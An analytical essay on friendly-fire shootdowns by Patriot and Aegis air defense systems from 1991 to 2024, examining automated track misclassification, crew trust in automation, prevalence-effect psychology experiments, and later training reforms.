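Government Executive reports that the battery's crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system misidentified the jet as an enemy. If so, the main check, a person at the controls who could stop a launch, was already missing when the F-16 arrived. The report came out while the military was still investigating, and public sources do not give the exact label the system assigned to the jet or how much time was available.

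The Patriot system misidentified the jet as an enemy, and the pilot also made an identification error. The Defense Science Board writes that the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The pilot's error was more excusable because the battery was threatening the aircraft, whichever side it belonged to.

The incident also bears on how dangerous it would have been for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to wait. That crew feared an anti-radiation missile. An American one did hit a Patriot battery during the war, but it wrecked the radar without injuring the battery's crew. Such missiles home in on the antenna, not the control station. One lucky outcome does not show that the crew that fired on the Tornado was safe, and a battery without a radar can't protect troops from ballistic missiles. But failing to stop a real anti-radiation missile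 might have done less harm than that crew feared at three in the morning.

### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot battery fired. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so the system could pick targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

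The accounts agree that the Patriot operators thought they were dealing with a missile, but they give two versions of what the radar had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command center mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board and Hawley (2007) also describe an aircraft classified as a ballistic missile.

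Ten years later, Hawley gave a different account. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, so there was nothing where the radar showed a target. The battery launched a PAC-3, a new type of interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker at the end of its flight. The seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto the F/A-18, which was nearby. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

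In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol guesses at how a false track could arise. A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar radars are tracking the same target in the same mode, one may pick up a signal that the other sent. The timing is then wrong, and the computer can place a "ghost" missile where there is nothing. According to MIT Technology Review, Postol's hypothesis also has the system matching such ghosts to real aircraft in the area. The truth would then lie between the two versions, because the track would begin as a ghost and end up attached to a jet.

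Both kinds of error happened during the war. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who lived with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* that its crew sometimes saw incoming missiles that did not exist and sometimes saw American aircraft identified as missiles. Hawley's later account explains more of what happened to the F/A-18, and his team had read documents from the inquiries. But he was writing 14 years after the event and contradicts his own earlier summary, while Central Command's conclusion came from a formal investigation. There is not enough public evidence to decide between Hawley's later account and Central Command's conclusion.

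The kind of training that might have helped depends on whether the software misclassified a real aircraft or the track was a ghost, a false track with no aircraft there. If the software misclassified a real aircraft, the crews needed practice with friendly aircraft that carry the wrong label. That practice would not have prepared them for a ghost; they needed scenarios with false tracks for that. The ratio of friendly flights to missiles would also be the wrong base rate for ghosts, because their number depends on how many radars are operating close together. An IFF query would not have helped with a ghost either, because there would have been no aircraft to reply.

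It also affects how much weight to give agreement between two batteries and a command center. Their agreement is strong evidence if the three crews reached the same conclusion independently, but crews that share data, or whose radars are interfering with one another, may all repeat the same mistake.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. After the shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense, and no Patriot battery fired again during the war.

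| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Anti-radiation missile | Enemy, exact label unpublished | Ballistic missile |
| Time to decide | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Checks that failed | Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 codes, direct link to headquarters | Crew reportedly under cover, system in automatic mode | Launchers on standby, with the system still in automatic mode |

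### Expectation and the other causes

Changing any one of three causes might have saved the Tornado without requiring the crew to think differently. The RAF inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented both the false label and the engagement. Tighter software criteria would probably have done the same if they had excluded a descending jet. Stricter rules of engagement could have blocked the shot even with the wrong label on the screen.

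Expectation mattered later, when the crew had to decide whether to believe a false label. The crew had learned to engage early, and the inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. This finding is the best evidence that training contributed. A crew that had often seen false labels in training would have had a reason to use whatever time was left.

Even so, this evidence concerns trust in the machine and speed of reaction more than the mix of targets. The crew could have fired for the same reasons after training on thousands of friendly aircraft, if the system had labeled them all correctly. The crew could also have fired out of fear, because the screen showed a missile heading for the battery. The public summary does not report what the crew thought the odds were, so the role of their sense of the base rate is an inference.

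The case that expectation caused the F/A-18 shootdown is weaker still. By April 2 the crews knew that Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft, and their commanders had told them to hold their launchers back. If recent events shape what people expect, these should have made the crews more cautious. According to Hawley, the tactical director was being cautious, and the missile launched because the director misunderstood what his order would do. Expectation may explain why he and others mistook the track for a real missile, but it doesn't explain the launch.

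The Defense Science Board came closest to blaming the mix of hostile and friendly tracks. It wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to a war with few missiles and many friendly flights. This judgment covers the whole system, including training. The board ranked this problem third among the shortfalls it described, after the poor performance of Mode 4 and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It also warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

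There is also a good argument for the training. A crew that hesitates over every missile label will eventually let a real missile through, and Iraq was thought to have chemical warheads. The board reports that the coalition wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude partly because of concern about these warheads. Intercepting at high altitude leaves crews less time to check the label. Patriot's record against the nine missiles suggests that quick reactions and trust in the system worked when the label was right.

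All the American crews went through the same training system, and most of them shot down no friendly aircraft. Riggs's account suggests that some saw false missile tracks and wondered whether they were real. Judging how strongly training pushed crews to believe wrong labels requires knowing how many wrong labels appeared and how many the crews rejected. If 200 appeared and the crews fired on two, they rejected 99% of them despite the problems the inquiries criticized, but if only four appeared, they believed half. The unclassified reports do not give the total number of wrong labels.

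## Experiments on how target frequency changes human decisions, from 2005

Psychologists can test in a laboratory how target frequency changes decisions, whereas investigators cannot rerun a shootdown with more airliners on the screen to see whether the crew would still have fired. In these experiments, psychologists show people hundreds of images, vary how often a target appears while keeping the task and the consequences of mistakes the same, and count the misses and false alarms. They call the resulting change in errors the prevalence effect.

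### Misses when targets are rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, which prompted most of the later work. Volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

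People also seem to respond to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The same could be true of harmless objects, but the game did not test that. An air defense crew might see friendly aircraft all day and still rarely see one particular kind, such as a jet with a dead transponder descending toward the battery.

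Professionals are not immune. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

The most complete summary is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14. (These standard deviations measure how much people differ from one another, so they are not the units of d′.) Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The criterion shift was larger when the gap between the two frequencies was larger, and there was no reliable difference between professionals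 and novices.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals mostly publish striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Even so, the direction of the shift is about as well established as anything in this field. Target frequency mainly changes how much evidence people want before they say "target", and has little effect on how well they can tell targets from other things.

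Rare targets also make people stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that searchers have a criterion for accepting an item as a target and a quitting threshold, which sets how long they search before answering "no target". Quitting early is a serious problem when searching a cluttered X-ray, but it matters less once radar software has turned an echo into a labeled track, because the crew no longer has to find the object. The Stark's crew, for example, had been tracking the jet that fired on the ship.

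Some misses may have less to do with either threshold than with wandering attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. This could explain why a crew misses a target on a long, quiet watch, but not why it would fire at an airliner.

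### False alarms when targets are common

Hostile-heavy training makes targets too common, the reverse of baggage screening, where they are rare. In one experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied the share of trials with a target smoothly between 100% and zero over 1,000 trials. When targets were very common, people lowered their criterion for reporting one and raised more false alarms.

One explanation is that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) proposes this for rare targets, and the same reasoning applies to common ones. If a scenario has 90 hostile tracks and 10 friendly ones, a crew that makes three mistakes of each kind misses about 3% of the hostile tracks but calls 30% of the friendly ones hostile.

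People may also guess from frequency alone. In *Prevalence-based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), participants answered "target present" more often and faster when the search was difficult and targets were common. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with no targets. This is the closest laboratory parallel to an air defense crew seeing an attack because it expects one.

But such guesses may depend on the task being divided into trials. A participant who has found nothing still has to press a button, and knowing that most trials have a target helps them guess. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) reports experiments without separate trials, in which people watched continuously and responded only when they noticed a target. They missed more targets when targets were rare, but target frequency had no effect on false alarms.

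This result weakens the link between common targets and false alarms in air defense, because a radar watch is continuous. Some of the link remains, because operators must make a decision about an approaching aircraft labeled "unknown assumed enemy", much as participants must on each trial. But there is less evidence about common targets than about rare ones. Caruso and colleagues left high frequencies out of their meta-analysis, noting that researchers examine them less often.

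### Friend-or-foe shooting tasks

William Helton's group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand deliberately used very common targets. Its work grew out of the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), a computer test in which people respond to every digit except 3. The 3 appears in only 11% of trials, and people often respond to it by mistake.

Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, turned this into two shooting experiments with infrared guns. In the first, students walked through a building and met research assistants in nine zones. Assistants in hats were foes and those without were friends, but all of them aimed at the student. In the second, 13 participants stood in a hallway while an assistant stepped into a doorway every four seconds, and the direction of the assistant's cap showed whether to fire. The same participants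 also did the task with digits, pulling the trigger of a gun that rested on their laps.

| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot | Foes not shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 7 people | 11% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Building, 7 people | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Building, 7 people | 89% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Doorway, 13 people | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Doorway, 13 people | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| Digits on a screen, same 13 people | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
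| Digits on a screen, same 13 people | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% |

The building experiment is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. At 89% foes, each student met only four friends, so the 23.5% figure comes from about 28 encounters. By this count, the seven students together shot roughly six to eight friends in each of the three conditions, even though the risk to each friend rose. The researchers also dropped an eighth student and gave different reasons in their two reports. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Friendly fire and the proportion of friends to foes*, called the student an extreme outlier, but in the 2015 paper they wrote that the student had failed to follow instructions.

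The doorway experiment is better evidence because each person had 180 trials. On average, participants shot six or seven of about 20 friends when foes were common, and about two of 160 friends when foes were rare.

Wilson and colleagues argue that a rapid series of shots creates a habit of pulling the trigger, and that participants shot friends because they could not stop in time, not because they mistook them for foes. Participants who responded faster shot more friends (the correlation was −0.64 in the doorway task). Errors were also more common in the digit task, where digits came every 1.15 seconds, than in the doorway task.

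A lowered criterion and a trigger habit both increase false alarms. A person with a lowered criterion decides that a doubtful figure is probably a foe, while a person with a trigger habit may fire even when they know the figure is a friend. If only the criterion had moved in the doorway task, d′ would have stayed the same, but d′ calculated from the group averages dropped from about 4.5 to 3.0 when foes became common. That fits the habit explanation, although d′ is unreliable when people hit nearly every foe, because a few late shots can change it a lot.

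Habit can also cause misses. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff found that people searching for rare targets often knew they had seen one but had already pressed the "no target" button. They missed far fewer when they could correct their answers. Habit matters less in harder searches. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, forcing people to respond more slowly did not reduce misses of rare targets.

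Researchers still disagree about why people make errors on the SART. Some think that people stop taking in what is on the screen. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, argue instead that the errors come from a general readiness to respond, or "trigger happiness", which is close to a low criterion.

The habit explanation does not fit the historical cases well. A trigger habit forms over many shots in quick succession, but Patriot batteries in Iraq engaged an average of one missile per 200 battery-days. On the Vincennes, the captain held his fire past the distance at which he had said he would shoot. If frequent targets in training contributed to these shootdowns, they more likely did so by affecting what the crews believed about a track than by giving them a habit of firing.

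*Examining cognition in action* (2025) provides some evidence that the SART is relevant to soldiers. It compared soldiers' scores on laboratory attention tasks, including the SART, with their performance in simulated shooting drills, and reported that the laboratory tasks predicted performance in the drills. This finding concerns which soldiers make mistakes, and does not show that a different mix of targets in training would change how many they make.

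### When a category becomes rare

In 2018 Levari and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They showed people dots one at a time, in colors from blue to purple, and asked whether each dot was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change.

Hostile tracks become far rarer when an air defense crew moves from a hostile-heavy scenario to an ordinary watch. If the same effect occurred there, ambiguous aircraft would look more hostile to the crew as real attackers became scarce. The crew would make more false alarms on watch than in training, even if training had not given it a wrong idea of how common hostile tracks are.

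Feedback explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two effects. Lyu and colleagues (2021) had people make the same judgments with and without feedback after each answer. People given feedback became more cautious about a category as it grew rare, while those without it tended to become less cautious, though less reliably. People who get feedback soon notice that most of their "target" answers are wrong, whereas people without it notice only that they have not said "target" for a while and may suspect that they are overlooking something.

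Later studies have mostly confirmed that feedback matters, but the concept change has been hard to reproduce. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used pictures of skin lesions and found only a tiny shift without feedback, well within the range expected by chance. Caruso and colleagues describe two more recent studies, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells. In both, the usual caution about rare targets disappeared without feedback, but people did not become reliably more willing to say "target".

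Crews on watch get little feedback. An aircraft that turns away after a radio warning may have been harmless all along, or the warning may have scared it off. Laboratory experiments that give feedback after every trial therefore probably overstate how cautious a crew would become on a quiet watch.

### How long a learned criterion lasts

Hostile-heavy training could influence what crews did on watch only if its effect outlasted the training. Some experiments suggest that such effects fade quickly. In 2005 Brown and Steyvers estimated that people need about 14 trials to adjust their criterion when a task switches between easy and difficult. In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment with gradually changing target frequencies, people seemed to rely on the last two or three dozen trials. A crew that adjusted this fast could lose the expectations it formed in a drill during its first busy hours on watch.

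Wolfe's 2022 study is the best evidence that the effects of target frequency can last longer. Participants used a phone app to judge whether a photograph showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each block had 80 photographs, and either 20% or 50% showed melanoma. Participants learned whether they were right after each answer in some blocks but not in others. They could complete up to four blocks a day for six days. Of the 803 participants, 630 finished at least one block, and the main analysis covered 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks.

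After a block with feedback, people called more lesions melanoma in the next block if 50% of the lesions had been melanoma, and fewer if 20% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on what people did next. Sensitivity hardly changed.

Wolfe expected the effect to fade after about 40 photographs, but it was just as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. The pattern was also the same in pairs of blocks more than two hours apart, and about 16% of all pairs were at least a day apart. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact, such as the capital of Sweden, which people do not forget within hours.

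In one sequence, people completed a block with common targets and feedback, then one with rarer targets and no feedback. This sequence is the closest to an air defense crew's scored drills followed by quiet watches. The first block made people significantly more willing to say "melanoma" in the second. When the second block included accurate feedback, the feedback did not remove the effect within 80 photographs.

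The effect was modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. People still responded to the target frequency in the current block, at least when they had feedback. The results therefore fit a criterion that depends on both recent experience and what people learned earlier. An experiment in which the frequency drifts continuously might not show the effect of earlier learning, because it has no distinct initial frequency for people to learn.

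Other studies support this. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) reports usable data from 25 people who looked for cancerous blood cells. Those who started with feedback showed a strong prevalence effect. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that starting with feedback could shift people's criterion in a later part without feedback.

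People seem more likely to carry a decision criterion from one task to another when the tasks look alike. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, Son, Park and Hyun (2016) had people alternate between two searches. Targets appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of trials in the first search and always in 50% of trials in the second. The first search influenced answers in the second when the items looked alike, but not when they looked different. This suggests that operators trained on a simulator that copies the real console would bring to the real task both the skills they learned and a criterion shaped by the simulator's target frequencies. However, the result comes from a short conference abstract, and participants did both searches in the same session.

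Wolfe suggests that the frequency of targets in training could have long-term effects on people's criterion, particularly if they get little feedback later, but he lists this as an open question. His participants did the same task twice on the same app rather than moving from a course to a job. The experiments make it plausible that a crew keeps a criterion from its drills for hours or days, but they do not cover the weeks or months that may pass between training and an unexpected aircraft.

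### Retraining, feedback and instructions

Researchers have looked for ways to lower the criterion of people such as airport screeners, so that they miss fewer rare targets. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including having two people search together, slowing people's responses, and adding common targets of another kind. The only method that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback between long blocks with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

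Caruso and colleagues report that the lower criterion persisted into the blocks after each burst. Wolfe and colleagues used the method again in a 2013 study with newly trained airport screeners.

Bursts of frequent targets with feedback would be dangerous for an air defense crew, whose false alarms can have worse consequences than the bag search that usually follows one at an airport. A crew gets such a burst when it leaves a quiet watch for a scored drill full of attackers. The experiments suggest that it would return to watch more willing to call a track hostile. Wolfe's 2022 results imply that a scored drill with few attackers would make the crew less willing to do so, but would also lead to more misses.

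Practice may help mainly with the kinds of targets it includes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* mixed probe trials, which had known targets and feedback, into a search for rare targets. With the probes, people missed fewer rare targets, but when they were looking for two kinds, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the probes contained it. If the same holds for harmless objects, adding ordinary airliners to a drill may do little to help a crew judge an unusual one.

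*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding test cases with targets to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

The timing of feedback may also matter. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger criterion shift than no feedback, but summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect. The finding on summaries is weak because all the evidence for it comes from a single publication. It suggests that a crew that learns of its mistakes only in a debriefing may adjust less than one that learns of each mistake immediately.

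Researchers have also made people find more rare targets by falsely telling them that they had missed some. In a breast-screening task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated reports of misses made people so willing to report cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. This suggests that people's beliefs about their errors and the odds matter more than the true odds.

Even before the first trial, instructions can change how often people expect to see a target. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021) told some people that each image contained "up to two" targets and others that it contained "one or two". Every image contained at least one target, but the people told "up to two" missed more targets, because that wording allowed for images with none.

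If a few words can change people's answers, briefings may have mattered as much as drills in the Gulf and Iraq. The air warfare adviser on the Vincennes admitted that the July 4 warning had influenced him. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, give the similar example of a pilot who hears that only the enemy is north of a river and may then fire too early at the first thing he sees there. They believe such expectations played a major role in several attacks by American aircraft on friendly troops, including one on Marines near Nasiriyah in 2003. They base this on news reports of the attacks, not on an experiment.

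Telling crews the real odds in a briefing might correct what they learned from a drill, and it would take little effort. But a crew told to "expect an attack this weekend" may lower its criterion for calling a contact hostile, even if its training was balanced.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Most participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers without military training, and those in the friend-or-foe tasks had little or no experience with firearms. Professionals show similar effects in their own fields, but a radiologist's expertise differs from an air defense operator's. Wolfe's study of skin lesions included only one person who identified as a dermatologist.

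The range of frequencies is also too narrow. The best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds, so that is the natural scale for comparing laboratory changes with real ones. Going from 50% to 20% targets, as in Wolfe's study, changes the logarithm by 1.4, and going from 50% to 1% changes it by 4.6. A crew that trains with equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks and then meets one hostile track among 4,000 friendly ones faces a change of 8.3. If people carry over only part of what they learned, a larger change could leave them further from the right criterion, but it might be easier to notice.

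Still images and short sessions leave out most of what a crew does. A crew watches a track develop over minutes, discusses it, and can ask for more information or wait, while a participant in these experiments must answer yes or no to a photograph. Participants who make a mistake lose at most points or a small prize. The experiments therefore show that target frequency can change decisions when little is at stake, but not how much it matters when either a miss or a false alarm could kill hundreds of people.

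Stress could make early training more important than the experiments suggest. Greitzer and Andrews cite research in which people under stress went back to the behavior they had learned first, even when they had later learned something better. They also cite evidence that well-practiced skills hold up better under stress. A crew that spent its first months on attack drills might therefore return to what it learned in those drills during a crisis, despite later lessons about civil traffic, though the prevalence experiments have not tested this.

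Automated aids add another gap because people at a Patriot or Aegis screen judge a machine's label as well as the object. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis, examined how poor visibility and the reliability of an identification aid affected infantry decisions to shoot at friends or enemies. An aid's reliability is a separate influence from how often enemies appear. Caruso and colleagues list AI cues among the factors that can change the prevalence effect, but their meta-analysis does not measure the cues' influence.

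The Navy's TADMUS sessions in the 1990s had the realism these studies lack, but the researchers did not compare different proportions of hostile tracks. A direct test of the historical argument would combine the two approaches by training some crews on mostly hostile tracks and others on mostly friendly ones, then having all of them stand the same long, quiet simulated watch weeks later.

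## Crew retraining after 2003 and the shootdowns of the 2020s

After Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen over Iraq in 2003, two groups of experts advised the Army on how to keep it from happening again. Both reported in late 2004 and wanted operators to have more control over firing decisions and more demanding training.

### Operator control and "unbriefed surprises"

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reported first. It called its work the Patriot Vigilance project because General Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and an "absolute trust in automation". Vane already had detailed reconstructions of the shootdowns, and he wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley recounts that the team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people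 around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

The team traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Engineers had automated most of the work and left operators with whatever the software could not handle, paying little attention to what those tasks were or how to train someone for them. The team recommended that the Army rethink the division of work so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews.

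A month later the Defense Science Board gave similar advice. Its full report is classified, but in two unclassified extracts quoted by Hawley, the board called for a "man-in-the-loop" approach, in which operators understand and control each engagement, and for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". According to SpaceNews, the board thought friendly fire was likely whenever the sky was as crowded with friendly aircraft as it had been over Iraq, but still wanted the Pentagon to do more to limit the risk.

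Unbriefed surprises would correct a fault GAO found in the Aegis tests of the 1980s, in which crews knew roughly when and from where the drones would come. But a trainer could follow the board's advice and still make nearly every track hostile, because a surprise can be an unfamiliar kind of attacker as well as a friendly jet that the system has labeled as a missile.

Trainers could also use too many false labels. If half the missile labels in a drill are wrong, crews may learn to hesitate over correct ones. Hawley has warned against trusting the system too little as well as too much, because operators who keep intervening during a mass missile attack may fall behind.

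### The PDB-6 test

The Army designed a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq. It then tested the software with soldiers in what it called a limited user test. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), places the test between the summer of 2006 and early 2007. Hawley's team evaluated the soldiers' performance.

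The test also included a new control room, the Fire Coordination Center, which was part of the battalion's command post and resembled the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the crews in the batteries' trucks. Hawley writes that the Army was implicitly admitting that "two people inside a van" were no longer enough. A larger team can draw on more information but may take longer to decide, so the Army had to test whether the center was both accurate and quick. The Vincennes had such a room when it misidentified an airliner in 1988, which suggests that the layout alone doesn't prevent misidentification.

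The test unit trained on the new software from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. It completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach the level of performance those events were meant to produce. Hawley's team saw low standards, unsuitable teaching methods, too little work on air battles and inadequate reviews after each exercise. The inadequate reviews matter for the criterion crews use to call a track hostile, because people in laboratory studies adjust their criterion mostly when they learn which of their answers were wrong. Without good reviews, a crew could "shoot down" a friendly aircraft in a drill and learn little from it.

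Hawley wrote that fratricides were "still all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them. Tracks disappeared from the system or became attached to the wrong data, and units lost their network connections. He does not publish a count.

When a poorly trained crew fires at a friendly aircraft, the mistake could come from the software, the crew or both, and the PDB-6 test could not show which. Planners made the results harder to interpret by rewriting test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley calls the outcome a "hollow test", GAO's term for one that takes place on schedule but teaches little about the system. The test is therefore weak evidence about how good the new software could have been with expert crews, but better evidence that it did not solve the problem for crews with ordinary Army training.

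Crews shot down friendly aircraft in the simulation, so the test must have included some, but it may not have included enough to measure how often crews fired at them. The Army had a single simulator for the test. DOT&E advised that later tests include representative numbers of friendly aircraft, and had made much the same request a year earlier.

Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard required. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored this conclusion, and his team came under "enormous pressure" to support releasing it on the promise of later fixes. The Army's air defense school had begun to develop better training, and one battalion took part in a demonstration, which he calls a tentative first step.

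### What had changed by 2017

The same complaint recurred with each new version of the software. In 2009 DOT&E reported that PDB-6.5 had met most of its objectives in developmental tests, but that in ground tests it had misclassified some targets and engaged some it should not have. DOT&E found training inadequate again in the user test of PDB-7, partly because the Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. In 2014 DOT&E wrote that there was no money to fix the training and that managers had decided to accept the risk to the results of the next operational test. The report does not describe this as a risk to friendly aircraft.

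The next version, PDB-8, successfully engaged all five targets in its operational test, but DOT&E still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. Five hits out of five is a good result, but the true hit rate could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level, and the result does not measure false alarms.

In *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS)*, which covers tests up to November 2011, DOT&E asks the Army to make its Patriot simulators model IFF. Without that, a simulator cannot give crews realistic practice with a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. A Patriot crew had shot down a Tornado in that situation eight years earlier, in 2003.

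Assessing the reforms in 2017, Hawley considered the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army had also increased oversight of firing decisions, and the Air Force still had to authorize any Patriot launch. Training now included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject the label it had given a track.

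Training was not much longer than before, and most of the new material was added to the old courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests, especially when operators faced unscripted situations that were new to them.

The last finding suggests that crews had learned to recognize particular traps better than to doubt labels in general. That would fit the experiment with probe trials, in which practice helped people most with the kinds of targets they had practiced on. But Hawley gives no error rates, so it isn't possible to tell how much the crews had improved on the familiar cases.

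According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Army has also stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past fratricides, although the system can still run in it. A person must therefore approve every shot, but the software still classifies each track and recommends what to do. Human approval adds little protection if the crew always accepts the recommendation. Hawley makes the same point about the Pentagon's rule that weapons stay under "positive human control". In his experience, officials often considered the rule satisfied if somebody was sitting at the controls.

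The Congressional Research Service does not explain how crews now engage ballistic missiles, for which they had needed the automatic mode in 1991.

These documents show that testers wanted realistic numbers of friendly aircraft, but their requests were advice about tests, not rules for training crews. Hawley's accounts of the reforms mention no required share of friendly or civil tracks. The changes he describes concern wrong labels, and a crew could meet many of those in training and still see far more attackers than it would on watch.

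### USS Gettysburg

Two decades after the Patriot losses, the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on December 22, 2024, local time, and narrowly missed another. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was supposed to protect. The two people aboard the downed jet ejected and survived.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: the Gettysburg had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier's group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake.

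Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the 152-page investigation, reports that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, or about once every two days across all the ships in the region. But most of those attempts came before the Gettysburg arrived. The carrier had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and the Gettysburg had joined it only on December 18.

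The two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An official in the group told investigators that a joint training period lasted two days, which left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Task & Purpose reports that the group had fewer training opportunities before deployment than it expected, and that investigators judged the cruiser's watchstanders inadequately trained.

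This is the closest the Gettysburg findings come to addressing the mix of friendly and hostile tracks in training. A cruiser that sails apart from its carrier gets little practice tracking the carrier's jets as they return. But the investigators' published conclusions concern coordination and proficiency, and the public accounts do not give the number of friendly aircraft in the crew's drills.

### The night of the shootdown

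The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defense, but its crew had not helped plan that day's attack on Houthi positions. The air wing's defense plan did not reach every unit that needed it. The Houthis then responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected, and the group reassigned some of the jets from the attack to help shoot them down. This put friendly jets in the same airspace as the drones they were hunting. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

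The systems the crew used to recognize those jets were failing. The Gettysburg relied on IFF and on Link 16, a data network that friendly aircraft can use to report their own positions. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening, and it had performed poorly for weeks. The cruiser's IFF equipment had repeatedly shown old replies or attached them to the wrong tracks, and TWZ reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. A radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had also reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed on it, and restored it only shortly before firing.

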